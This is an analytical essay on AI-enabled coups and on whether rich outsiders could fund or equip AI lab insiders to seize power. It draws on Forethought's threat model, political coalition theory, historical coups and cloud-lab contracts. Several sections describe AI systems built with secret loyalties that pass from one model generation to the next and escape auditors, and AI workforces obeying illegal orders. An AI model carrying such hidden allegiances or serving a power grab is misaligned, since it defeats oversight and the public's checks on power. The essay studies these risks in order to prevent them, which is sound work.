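# Wealthy outsiders as patrons and partners of AI lab insiders in a seizure of power

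## Who are the wealthy outsiders, and what could they bring to a power grab?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's insiders are the people with direct authority over its models or operations, such as executives and senior researchers. Wealthy outsiders are a larger group of rich individuals and firms without that authority, including venture capitalists, cloud companies, chip makers, political donors, and owners of newspapers and social platforms. An outsider becomes a patron by backing an insider or a political leader with money, influence or assets and expecting something in return, such as a share of the profits or a say in government.

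Whether someone is an insider or an outsider depends on the lab in question. Elon Musk is an insider at xAI, the AI developer he founded, and an outsider at OpenAI. Google owns a frontier lab and a good part of the computing capacity that other developers need.

A power grab means taking or keeping control of a state, or of comparable power, by illegitimate means and without effective checks. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, describes two main types of coup that don't involve AI. In a military coup, senior officers send troops to occupy key buildings and declare themselves in charge. In an executive coup, the head of government packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until little constrains him. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century and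 an authoritarian state by 2020. Coups by companies are rare. Davidson's precedent is the "banana republic", where a rich American fruit company acted as a patron, arranging for soldiers to seize power in a poor country to serve the company's interests.

Influence is much broader. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over others' resistance. A donor whose calls a minister returns has a little of this power. Lobbying is the organised use of influence on laws and officials, and it is legal within the rules even when the results are lopsided. The next legislature can repeal a law that lobbyists won, a court can strike it down, and a newspaper can make it embarrassing, but these remedies no longer work after a power grab.

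Some cases don't fall clearly on either side of that line. Qureshi reports from an interview that Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or a dramatic end to democracy, because an elite with very strong AI might simply get around the existing checks. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats power grabs, economic forces and the erosion of people's ability to understand events as separate dynamics that feed one another. On that account, concentrated wealth makes it easier for the richest to gain political influence and then to prepare a power grab. Most lawful influence never leads to that, though, and evidence of influence alone doesn't show that someone is planning a power grab.

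### A threat model built around insiders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought report, is the usual starting point for thinking about AI and coups. Davidson and colleagues begin by observing that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of them may refuse. They ask what happens to that safeguard once AI systems surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and can also control robots that do the physical work. They say explicitly that this requires AI far beyond what existed when they wrote. They identify three risk factors.

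One is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leader rather than to the institution. Their military scenario doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions at the outset. Tensions with a rival power are rising, the armed forces are buying robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be obeyed. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out illegal orders that a human army would have resisted.

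Another is secret loyalty. A chief executive who has already replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI could tell those systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until models with that allegiance were running in the government and the army. Davidson sees real technical obstacles, and told AXRP that a company would have to worry about someone discovering a better test years later and running it on an old copy of the model. A president, by contrast, can demand loyal military AI openly and call it legitimate. The chief executive may not need many secretly loyal systems, though. Davidson thinks a tenth of the military's systems would be enough if the rest defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

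The remaining factor is exclusive access. If only a few executives or officials can use the strongest models, they have a large advantage over everyone who might stop them, whether in political strategy, hacking or designing new weapons. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, because outside auditors with weaker AI may be unable to find a loyalty that stronger AI has hidden.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. This follows fairly directly from the mechanisms of such a coup, since each of these people already controls the models, the institution that would deploy them, or the troops that the models would replace.

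Davidson and colleagues' analysis leaves very little role for a rich person who controls none of those. It treats money mostly as a barrier, since rising costs reduce the number of labs that can compete. It treats shareholders as a restraint, and one of its proposed rules is that AI should not help executives undermine oversight by boards or shareholders. A coup leader who had human supporters at the start could later replace all of them with loyal AI, "including their closest allies". A footnote mentions one route to power through wealth, called outgrowing the state, but places it outside the analysis. On this route, an AI company with a monopoly and trillion-dollar revenues lawfully buys up most of a country's resources and becomes the government in practice. The fortune belongs to the company, not its backers. This would not count as a power grab in the strict sense, because no step in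 it need be illegitimate, although the result might be just as hard to reverse.

The weak point in this dismissal of outsiders is that allies become disposable only once AI can do what they did. Until then, an ambitious insider is running a company that has to buy chips, raise capital and get permission from governments. A patron could therefore still decide whether the insider reaches the point where allies are disposable.

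### Money

An outsider's simplest contribution is capital. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says that working at the frontier takes resources unlike anything modern industry has seen. He worries that the incentives of a few organisations and individuals are producing concentration that nobody designed. According to Davidson and colleagues, frontier development costs were growing about 2.5-fold a year, which compounds to nearly sixteenfold in three years. They cite a forecast that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, with data centres costing hundreds of billions.

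Stargate, the data-centre venture that President Trump announced in January 2025, shows how much an AI lab can depend on outside money. The plan was to build 20 data centres for $500 billion. OpenAI is the lab at its centre, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took responsibility for the financing at the launch. Nothing about Stargate suggests a power grab. But without a financier on this scale, a lab's leaders lack the computing capacity to stay ahead of rivals and so to have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

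It is less clear how much of a lead the money buys. The amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so poorer developers could often reproduce a frontier capability one or two years later. In normal times, then, capital buys only a temporary lead. But Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone delivering three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If something like that happened, a lead of a few months would be enormous, and an investor whose money had bought those months would have made a decisive contribution. At roughly the same point, however, the lab could stop needing investors, because its own revenues might run into the trillions.

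### Political allies

A lab's chief executive cannot order an army to adopt his models, exempt himself from regulation, award himself government contracts or stop the state from taking over his company. For these he needs people with political standing, which a wealthy outsider may have spent decades acquiring. Davidson and colleagues list lobbying for restrictions on competitors, plausibly justified on national security grounds, among the ways a leading lab could prolong its lead. A head of state attempting an executive coup also needs allies. As he dismantles checks on his power, opponents try to preserve them, and at present he needs a broad coalition and an ideology that supporters can rally behind.

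The present-day example is modest by comparison. Venture capitalists, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others have won amendments to state corporate law, according to Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group that opposes the changes. Legislators in Delaware, long the preferred state for incorporating companies, passed a law at the request of venture capital firms that gave those firms and other large early investors special rights. The group says such changes, overall, strengthen corporate insiders and make it harder for other shareholders, such as pension funds, to hold them accountable. The venture capital firms are the outsiders in this example, since Musk and Zuckerberg are insiders at their own AI companies and were lobbying for themselves.

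This is lawful lobbying in a state legislature, which is very far from control of a country. It bears on the threat model because Davidson and colleagues want to preserve shareholder oversight as one protection against an executive who misuses a lab's AI, and on this account outside investors helped to weaken that oversight for everyone except themselves. They presumably did so to protect their investments. A patron can remove an obstacle to a power grab without wanting or even imagining one.

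### Complementary assets

A complementary asset is something a lab needs to turn its models into money or power but may not own, such as data centres, chips, energy or an audience. Owners of computing hardware are the obvious candidates to supply one, because there are so few of them. In the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of global AI computing capacity.

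Without these firms, a lab would have no hardware to run its model on. Labs need that hardware for training and arguably need it even more afterwards, since the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe comes from running millions of copies at once. A cloud company could favour one lab over its rivals, helping to create the lopsided lead that makes a power grab feasible. It might also be able to block a power grab by refusing to supply the lab. Its choice would depend on its owners' interests at the time. Davidson and colleagues recommend keeping the stages of the AI industry in separate hands so that no single company decides everything.

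Weapons are also a complementary asset. Davidson told AXRP that nobody is likely to give a general-purpose model direct control of every drone and robot. Hundreds of different specialised systems would run them, and a lab hoping to control an automated army would have to get its influence into all of them past contractors and military reviewers who are looking for sabotage. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own products. He thinks this is because the weapons needed soldiers, who were loyal to the law, and because several competing suppliers would have had to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and collusion would be easier if one, two or three labs supplied the AI behind all of the weapons.

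Some wealthy outsiders could also bring a way to reach a large audience. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* argues that a military coup succeeds when the armed forces expect it to succeed. Nobody wants to be on the losing side of a fight, so a small faction that looks like the winner can bring the rest along. For this reason, plotters have often tried to seize the radio station early. A lab's leaders may have no equivalent of the radio station, even if they have a very persuasive model, but some wealthy outsiders own one.

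### Steering, or being used

There are two rival views of what patrons get in return for their support. The more common one is that they get to steer the people they fund. An insider who depends on someone else's capital or chips has to keep that person satisfied, and investors can write their demands into contracts and voting rights. Stead and Hobbs similarly expect that anyone who controls indispensable AI infrastructure could use that position to dictate terms and resist governance. 80,000 Hours adds that if automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital, people who already own a lot of capital become even more powerful.

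The competing prediction is that insiders and rulers will use their patrons and then subordinate them. Company leaders have historically had to rely on boards and senior executives, and heads of state on generals and officials. Stead and Hobbs think loyal AI could replace both groups. If it can replace generals, it could probably make investors dispensable too. Russia's oligarchs lost their power to a president they had backed, even without AI, and theories of political coalitions give reasons to expect this outcome whenever the stronger partner can safely break its promises.

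These expectations differ on what happens after the insider or ruler has become strong. At that point the patron's position depends on whether it still has something to withhold. A financier has nothing left to withhold once all the money is handed over, unless the deal came with votes, though one who pays in stages can hold back later payments. A chip maker can withhold next year's chips, which should make suppliers harder to discard than investors, at least until the lab can build its own supply or the government takes the factory. A political ally's position is probably the most fragile, since connections to the old government are worth little under a ruler who no longer answers to it.

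## Why would an insider share power with a rich partner?

An insider who shares power gives up money and control, and brings in someone who could later turn on him. *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2020) gives Angola at independence as an example. The faction that gained control shut out its rivals, knowing they would almost certainly keep fighting, because letting them in would have risked a coup from inside the government, which was the more imminent threat. An insider therefore needs a good reason to take on a rich partner. Political scientists and economists have modelled such reasons since the early 2000s, mostly for dictators. Their models also apply to a plot to seize power because plotters, like dictators and their allies, have no court that will enforce their deal.

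### What supporters cost

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors published one of the best-known of these theories in 2003. It describes political systems by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who could become one of a ruler's supporters, and the winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in office. The winning coalition is about half of the selectorate in a democracy and a tiny fraction of it in a personal dictatorship.

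*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reduces the theory to a single round in which a challenger tries to lure away one of the ruler's supporters. The challenger can promise to hand out all the government's revenue. But once in office he will choose the supporters he likes best, so a defector can't be sure of keeping her place. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue is $100 million, that 100 people could serve in the coalition and that a ruler needs 10 of them. The challenger can offer 10 people $10 million each. A defector has a one-in-ten chance of staying in his coalition, so the offer is worth $1 million to her. The ruler can keep his 10 supporters loyal by paying them $1 million each, which leaves him with $90 million.

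Now suppose AI cuts the number of people the ruler needs from 10 to 2. The challenger can offer each of them $50 million, but the chance of keeping a place falls to one in fifty, so the offer is still worth only $1 million. The ruler can therefore pay each of the two the same as before and keep the entire saving. In this model a supporter's pay depends on how many other people could take her place. If only four people could serve, each of the two would get $25 million. A patron who brings only money would therefore get little, while the owner of one of a handful of chip factories could get much more. But the model treats supporters as interchangeable, and a chip maker and a newspaper owner clearly aren't.

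### Making a promise believable

A patron pays before the seizure of power and collects most of the reward afterwards, when he may have nothing left to withhold. This is a commitment problem, in which the stronger party can break its promise once it has what it wanted, and the weaker party knows this in advance.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks what would make such a promise believable. He imagines an island whose ruler collects revenue and must fight off challengers who arrive at random. The ruler needs captains to win battles, but between battles they are only an expense, so he is tempted to stop paying them.

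The captains' likely reaction deters the leader from cheating them. Under what Myerson calls absolutism, each captain deals with the leader alone and can't see how he treats the others, so a cheated captain can leave but nobody else responds. If the captains meet at a court, they learn of each other's grievances, and after one betrayal they can all refuse to defend him against the next challenger. Myerson calls this a weak court, as distinct from a strong court, which can have the leader deposed immediately.

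In Myerson's numerical example, a leader with a strong court recruits 30 captains to match rivals who also have 30, and pays them five-sixths of the island's revenue. A leader with a weak court can't credibly recruit anybody once his rivals have more than about 16 captains, and for an absolute leader the limit is about 12. The temptation to cheat supporters is too large. Against rivals with 30 captains, keeping all the revenue until the next challenger arrives is worth 360 to the leader, while continuing to pay supporters is worth at most about 109. He is therefore better off giving his supporters the means to bring him down, because he can't recruit them otherwise.

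A weak court is least useful when challengers are rare, since losing everyone's support matters little if the next battle is far away. An insider who expects AI to deter challengers permanently is in this position. Secrecy makes his promises even less believable. Plotters have reason to keep their backers apart so that one leak doesn't expose everyone, but backers who have never met can't tell each other how he has treated them, which puts the leader close to Myerson's absolutism. Payment in advance can help, as Myerson shows for newly recruited captains. A patron might reasonably insist on shares or contracts before handing anything over.

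Gehlbach and colleagues also give a version of Myerson's model with only two supporters, which makes it easier to see what happens as a leader grows stronger. The important number is his chance of surviving a challenge with only one of them helping. Suppose that helping costs a supporter 1 each time, and that the leader's survival through two challenges is worth 1.2 to each supporter and 2 to him. He then has to pay each of them 0.8 to make helping twice worthwhile. With these illustrative values:

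- If his chance with one helper is below 60%, he pays both, because cheating either of them is too dangerous.
- Between 60% and about 83%, he would cheat one of them and take the risk. A council or party can prevent this by letting both supporters see whom he has paid, so that both abandon him if he cheats either.
- Above 83%, the council no longer works. Each supporter would rather help than see the leader fall, even after he has cheated her, so her threat to leave is empty.

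AI that can do a partner's job raises this percentage. By funding improvements in that AI, a patron could remove the leader's need to keep his word.

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) describes a similar slide in dictatorships. A dictator shares power because his allies could stage a coup, but they can't observe everything he does, so he can take power at their expense. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can threaten the ruler, and established once they can't. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that councils and parliaments restrain a dictator only while his allies' threat of rebellion is credible, and that he abandons these institutions when the balance of power shifts markedly in his favour.

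Meng sets a stricter condition in *Accessing the State*. An institution constrains a leader only if it gives other elites access to the state, and with it the means to challenge him. By that standard, a patron gets very little from a seat on an advisory council but would have something to bargain with if he ran the ministry that buys the government's computers. Some evidence suggests that formal institutions have limited effects. According to The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow*, ruling parties and legislatures reduce coups that reshuffle the leadership but have a negligible effect on coups that change the regime. The deterrent applied to fewer than 38% of coup attempts.

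### Which coalitions hold together

A patron also has to worry about his fellow plotters. The economist Gordon Tullock thought that a junta would tend to shrink to one man as its members plotted against each other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled that process formally in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the working paper behind their 2008 article. In their model, the shrinking can stop before only one man is left, and they expect juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two.

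In their model, each player has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more power than the rest of the ruling coalition can expel the others, and those who remain share the spoils in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise not to expel more members later. A pair is therefore unstable unless the two have exactly equal power, because the stronger one expels the weaker and keeps everything.

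Gehlbach and colleagues work through a case with four players whose powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10. Suppose these are, in order, a financier, a minister, a general and the head of an AI lab. The lab head is by far the strongest, but he ends up with nothing because the other three together hold 12 of the 22 units of power, which is enough to expel him. All three gain by doing so, and the financier's share of the spoils rises from about 14% to 25%.

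These three can also rely on one another. If the minister and the general expelled the financier, the general would then expel the minister, so the minister would refuse to take part. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, and none of the three is strong enough to act alone. The lab chief can't save himself by offering two of them a deal, because he is stronger than any two combined and they would expect him to expel them both afterwards.

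If better AI raises the lab chief's power from 10 to 13, he has 13 of 25 units and rules alone. The others do better by keeping him out while his power is between 5 and 12, and above 12 he doesn't need them.

AI can also make the financier useful, if it strengthens more than one player. If the lab chief stays at 10 and the general acquires enough AI-controlled drones to go from 5 to 8, the general outweighs the financier and the minister together, so they can no longer safely join him against the lab chief. The stable coalition is the lab chief, the general and the financier. The lab chief can't expel both partners because their combined 11 slightly exceeds his 10, and the general won't help him expel the financier because the lab chief could then expel the general too. The minister could provide the same balance, but he would take a larger share. The financier is safe only while the lab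 chief and the general are close in power. If the lab chief's power passes 11, he can expel both partners.

Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that the original numbers could represent the Soviet leadership after Stalin's death, when the others removed Lavrentiy Beria, the powerful security chief. If Stalin is added with a power of 20, all five stay in the coalition. The other four have just enough combined power to remove him, but if they did, the other three would then remove Beria.

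The model's main weakness for this subject is that it treats everyone's power as fixed and known to all, when an AI lab's power could change within months. A financier who expects the lab chief to reach 13 should refuse to help him get there, and might join the others in stopping him early. A financier who wrongly expects progress to level off at 10 could make a disastrous investment.

### What a patron stands to gain

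The selectorate model also implies that someone the current ruler rewards needs compensation for the risk of switching sides, while someone he has shut out will join a challenger for almost any promise. Rich people may be in either position. A prospering owner may want contracts, lighter regulation or influence over policy, but can often get these by lawful lobbying. An owner whose property the government has seized has more to gain from a new government and less to lose.

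Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, estimated what a coup was worth to owners of seized property. They looked for CIA attempts at regime change where the planning documents were declassified and the target government had expropriated a listed multinational, and found them in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. They used the documents to date 22 secret events, mostly official decisions to approve or cancel a plot. They then measured how far the affected companies' share prices moved over the following days, after allowing for the market and three other standard factors. They scaled the result by each company's exposure, the value of its seized assets relative to its stock market value.

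A hypothetical company that had lost all its assets would have gained 9.4% in the four days after an authorisation (standard error 2.7 percentage points) and more than 13% over sixteen days. The average company in the sample had lost about 18% of its assets, so it gained only 1.6% in four days. The public didn't know about the authorisations, which suggests that somebody was trading on leaked information. The estimate rose to 12.5% when Dube and colleagues dropped every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader. The effect disappeared when they moved the dates forwards or backwards, or substituted similar companies from the same industries.

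The four-day gain at full exposure varied widely by country. It was about 23% in Congo, 16.5% in Guatemala and 7% in Iran, but small and statistically insignificant in Chile and virtually zero in Cuba. American hostility to Fidel Castro was so open that the secret approval of a plot against him may not have surprised traders, or they may have doubted that the plot would work.

Guatemala also shows how much an owner's reward depends on who ends up in charge. The United Fruit Company had lost property there, and Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had sat on its board. Yet the estimated return at full exposure was minus 10% during the coup. The first junta to take over didn't support giving the property back. The return was plus 23% on the first day of the government led by Carlos Castillo Armas, the CIA's candidate, who eventually restored the assets.

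Dube and colleagues can't identify the traders and don't claim that corporate interests decided American policy, but they do document close contact between companies and planners. ITT, an American telecommunications company, offered the CIA $1 million to overthrow Chile's president, Salvador Allende. The study is good evidence that outside owners can profit from a coup, but much weaker evidence that they can cause one. The companies also had a foreign state to do the dangerous work, and a new government that owed its position to that state had reason to honour the bargain. An AI insider's patron would probably lack that advantage.

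### Two outsiders who tried

Some outsiders have tried to take power more directly. In March 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, led a mercenary plot to overthrow Teodoro Obiang, the president of oil-rich Equatorial Guinea, and replace him with Severo Moto, an exiled opposition politician. Mann later named Ely Calil, a London oil trader, as a leading organiser, which Calil denied. Mark Thatcher, a businessman and son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty in South Africa to helping finance a helicopter, but denied knowing about a coup.

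Zimbabwean authorities arrested Mann and dozens of other men when they tried to collect weapons in Harare. Police in Equatorial Guinea picked up a small advance party. The backers could buy a plane and hire soldiers, but they had no significant force inside the country. Each purchase gave another person or government a chance to discover the plan, and South African intelligence had already heard about it. Even if the coup had succeeded, the backers would have had to rely on Moto to keep whatever promises he had made.

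Pedro Carmona got much further. He led Fedecámaras, Venezuela's main business federation, which had joined the largest trade union confederation in a general strike against President Hugo Chávez. On 11 April 2002, after a march in Caracas ended in deadly shootings, senior military officers forced Chávez from office and detained him. Carmona swore himself in as president the next day. He had no troops and no electoral mandate, so he depended entirely on the people who had put him in office.

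He began losing them within hours. He dissolved the National Assembly and dismissed the Supreme Court by decree, left the union leaders out of his cabinet, and chose a naval officer as defence minister over the army's commander, Efraín Vásquez Velasco. By 13 April crowds were demanding Chávez's return, and the presidential guard and a paratroop brigade had sided with him. Vásquez Velasco made his support conditional on restoring the Assembly. Carmona resigned that day, and Chávez was back in the palace early the next morning. In the worked example's terms, Carmona behaved like the player with 13 when he had perhaps 3. The officers served as a strong court, and he hadn't met their terms.

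### Does AI shrink the coalition?

Carmona fell because soldiers changed their minds, whereas the Forethought threat model is about rulers whose forces can't do that. AI could plausibly reduce the number of people a leader needs to follow orders or give advice. It may matter even more in jobs where capable people are dangerous to the leader. Egorov and Sonin (2026) note in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* that dictators commonly appoint loyalists to posts that require competence, and attribute this to the ruler's concern with survival. A ruler with an AI system that was both competent and loyal would not have to sacrifice competence for loyalty. No historical case tests this, and the coalition models only show what would follow if it were true.

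The usual answer is that a ruler with AI would still need chips, electricity and some public acceptance. Chips and electricity do seem to require other people for as long as humans build and repair the factories and power stations. But the ruler could seize a factory and keep its engineers on as employees, without making its owner a partner. The main drawback for him would be less investment later. Myerson (2008), in *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization*, models how a government's temptation to expropriate holds back investment, and how a ruler can raise more revenue by liberalising, at greater political risk to himself. A ruler who needs new chip plants over the next decade therefore has a reason to treat their owners well, but he has much less reason if he believes he already has enough computing capacity to secure his position. The share that owners could demand in the meantime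 would depend on their bargaining with whoever controls the AI.

Legitimacy is harder to seize, but it may do little for the patron. Myerson draws on the philosopher David Hume and the economist Thomas Schelling to argue that a government's power depends on shared recognition. People obey a ruler because they expect everyone else to obey him. Before a power grab, an insider might offer a lot for the help of a television network's owner or a respected public figure in creating that expectation, which is also why coup plotters have targeted radio stations. But in Myerson's model, once a ruler is established, the same recognition lets him govern between battles without the captains who put him in power.

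## What control do cloud companies get when they fund an AI lab?

Cloud companies rent out computing capacity from their own data centres. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have all put billions of dollars into AI labs that also rent from them. Their contracts with these labs are good evidence of what a rich outsider with real bargaining power asks for because, unlike the backer of a secret plot, a cloud company can sue if the other side breaks its promises, at least while the courts work.

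Most of the terms let the cloud company block something, delay it or profit from it. A power to direct the lab would go further, letting the company order it to train a particular model, replace its chief executive or give a politician special access. Blocking or delaying can still matter a great deal, because a lab that waits six months for chips may lose its lead.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

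In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer regulator, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff published the results in January 2025 in a report titled *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. Public reports put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. The staff withheld many details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership a term belongs to. They did not assess whether anyone broke the law.

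At least one cloud company had the right to advise its partner's leaders, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. A right of consent would let the investor veto a decision, but a lab that only has to consult its investor can ignore the advice. Advance notice gives an investor time to object, or to threaten to withhold something the lab wants. Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024.

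Exclusivity gave cloud companies a firmer kind of blocking power. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to rent capacity from anyone else. Another clause barred one of the labs from launching a new model on its own service before the model was on its partner's cloud, or from offering a substantially better model on its own service. An investor with that clause could delay the lab's launch by being slow to prepare its own. But the clause covers only models the lab sells, so it wouldn't stop an insider from keeping a model unreleased to have exclusive access to it.

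The labs also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon reportedly required $4 billion of spending over five years, which matched Amazon's first investment. The investor gets its money back as revenue, and the lab has less left to spend with a competitor. One cloud company saw little risk in the arrangement because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the lab failed, which also strengthened its bargaining position.

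Licences to the lab's technology improve that outside option further. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models and training methods, in some cases with the right to build products on it. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work by itself if OpenAI disappeared. A licence like that means Microsoft loses less if the two fall out, and makes it harder for an insider at OpenAI to be the only person with access to the strongest models, but it doesn't let Microsoft tell OpenAI what to do.

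Cloud companies learned a lot about their partners' businesses too. One saw customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one partnership let employees of one company work in the other's teams. A cloud company in that position might notice an unexplained jump in computing use, but it would be much less likely to notice a secret loyalty in a model, which Davidson and colleagues think could escape even auditors who are looking for one.

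Leaving a cloud company can take a long time even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. At the time of the report, Amazon and Google offered their AI chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that had written software for those chips would have had to rewrite part of it to leave.

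### Influence and control in British law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide how much control the same partnerships gave, because British merger law applies only if one company has at least material influence over another, meaning it can materially affect the other's commercial policy. A large minority stake, a board seat or a supply deal that the other company depends on can be enough. The next level, de facto control, means being able to determine that policy alone without a majority of the votes. The highest level, a controlling interest, normally means having the majority. Moving up a level counts as a new merger, which the CMA can investigate if the businesses are also big enough in Britain.

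The CMA opened its Microsoft case in December 2023, soon after Microsoft played a prominent part in OpenAI's leadership crisis. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. OpenAI's need for Microsoft's computing capacity was important to that judgement. In January 2025 the companies had replaced Microsoft's exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. The CMA thought this made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft. It also warned that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no concerns.

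In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google did not have even material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, and its cloud and distribution agreements were not exclusive. In September the CMA had closed its Amazon case without deciding whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small to give it jurisdiction.

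Material influence is a low threshold, and it concerns commercial policy. Microsoft could have had considerable influence over where OpenAI rented its servers without being able to make OpenAI join a political scheme. The money involved is also now many times larger than it was at the time of the Anthropic decisions.

### Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite their agreement

Microsoft's early contracts with OpenAI left it exposed to the commitment problem described in the previous section. Microsoft's rights did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system. By declaring AGI, the board could have denied Microsoft, its largest backer, access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

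The two companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%. If OpenAI declares AGI, an independent panel of experts now has to verify the claim. The main terms were:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. This category included models meant only for research or internal use.
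- OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft would give up its right of first refusal.
- OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Until then it would also sell its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, only on Azure.
- Microsoft could develop AGI itself or with other partners, within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology before the panel had verified AGI.

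The panel protects Microsoft against a self-serving declaration, but how well depends on its members, and the announcement didn't name them or explain how the companies would choose them. The gap in the research term is more worrying. An insider planning a power grab would probably rely on a model he kept inside the lab, and Microsoft could lose its rights to that kind of model as soon as the panel verified AGI.

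A further revision in April 2026 made the panel much less important. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's progress towards AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, although they normally have to appear on Azure first.

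Within about fifteen months, Microsoft gave up its power to stop OpenAI from using other suppliers, and then its power to keep OpenAI's products off other clouds. It ended up with a large shareholding, a long licence and a huge order for Azure. Microsoft seems to have been securing its profits, and I don't see anything in these terms that would let it command OpenAI. In practice, though, OpenAI still depended heavily on Microsoft.

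*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. According to those accounts, Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on delivering its services, and close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion.

### Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders

Anthropic's contracts became public in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. By the time it listed in November, it had disclosed about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The total had grown quickly. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a September draft of the prospectus, gives $518 billion across six partners.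 Anthropic couldn't cancel about 80% of that, or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. These were the five largest commitments in the draft:

| Supplier | Expected spending | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely none; neither side can cancel unless there is a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, to 2033 | Must pay for any shortfall |
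| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Must pay for any shortfall |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion, to 2029 | Mostly cancellable on 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |

If Anthropic moved its work from Amazon to another supplier, it would have to pay both. That gives Amazon a dependable income, but no say over what Anthropic does with the servers. Anthropic's deal with xAI is much less binding. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, names the supplier as SpaceX, xAI's parent company, and says that the right to cancel begins in 2027. If that right applies to both sides, Elon Musk could withdraw a competitor's computing capacity on three months' notice.

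Several of these suppliers also finance Anthropic, and they release some of the money only on conditions. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to a computing-capacity milestone, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. An investor can withhold such a payment if the lab misses its target, but can't add a new condition because it dislikes the lab's politics. Revenue targets also give a lab a reason to sell its best models widely, which works against both an insider who wants to keep them to himself and one who wants to delay a release for safety reasons.

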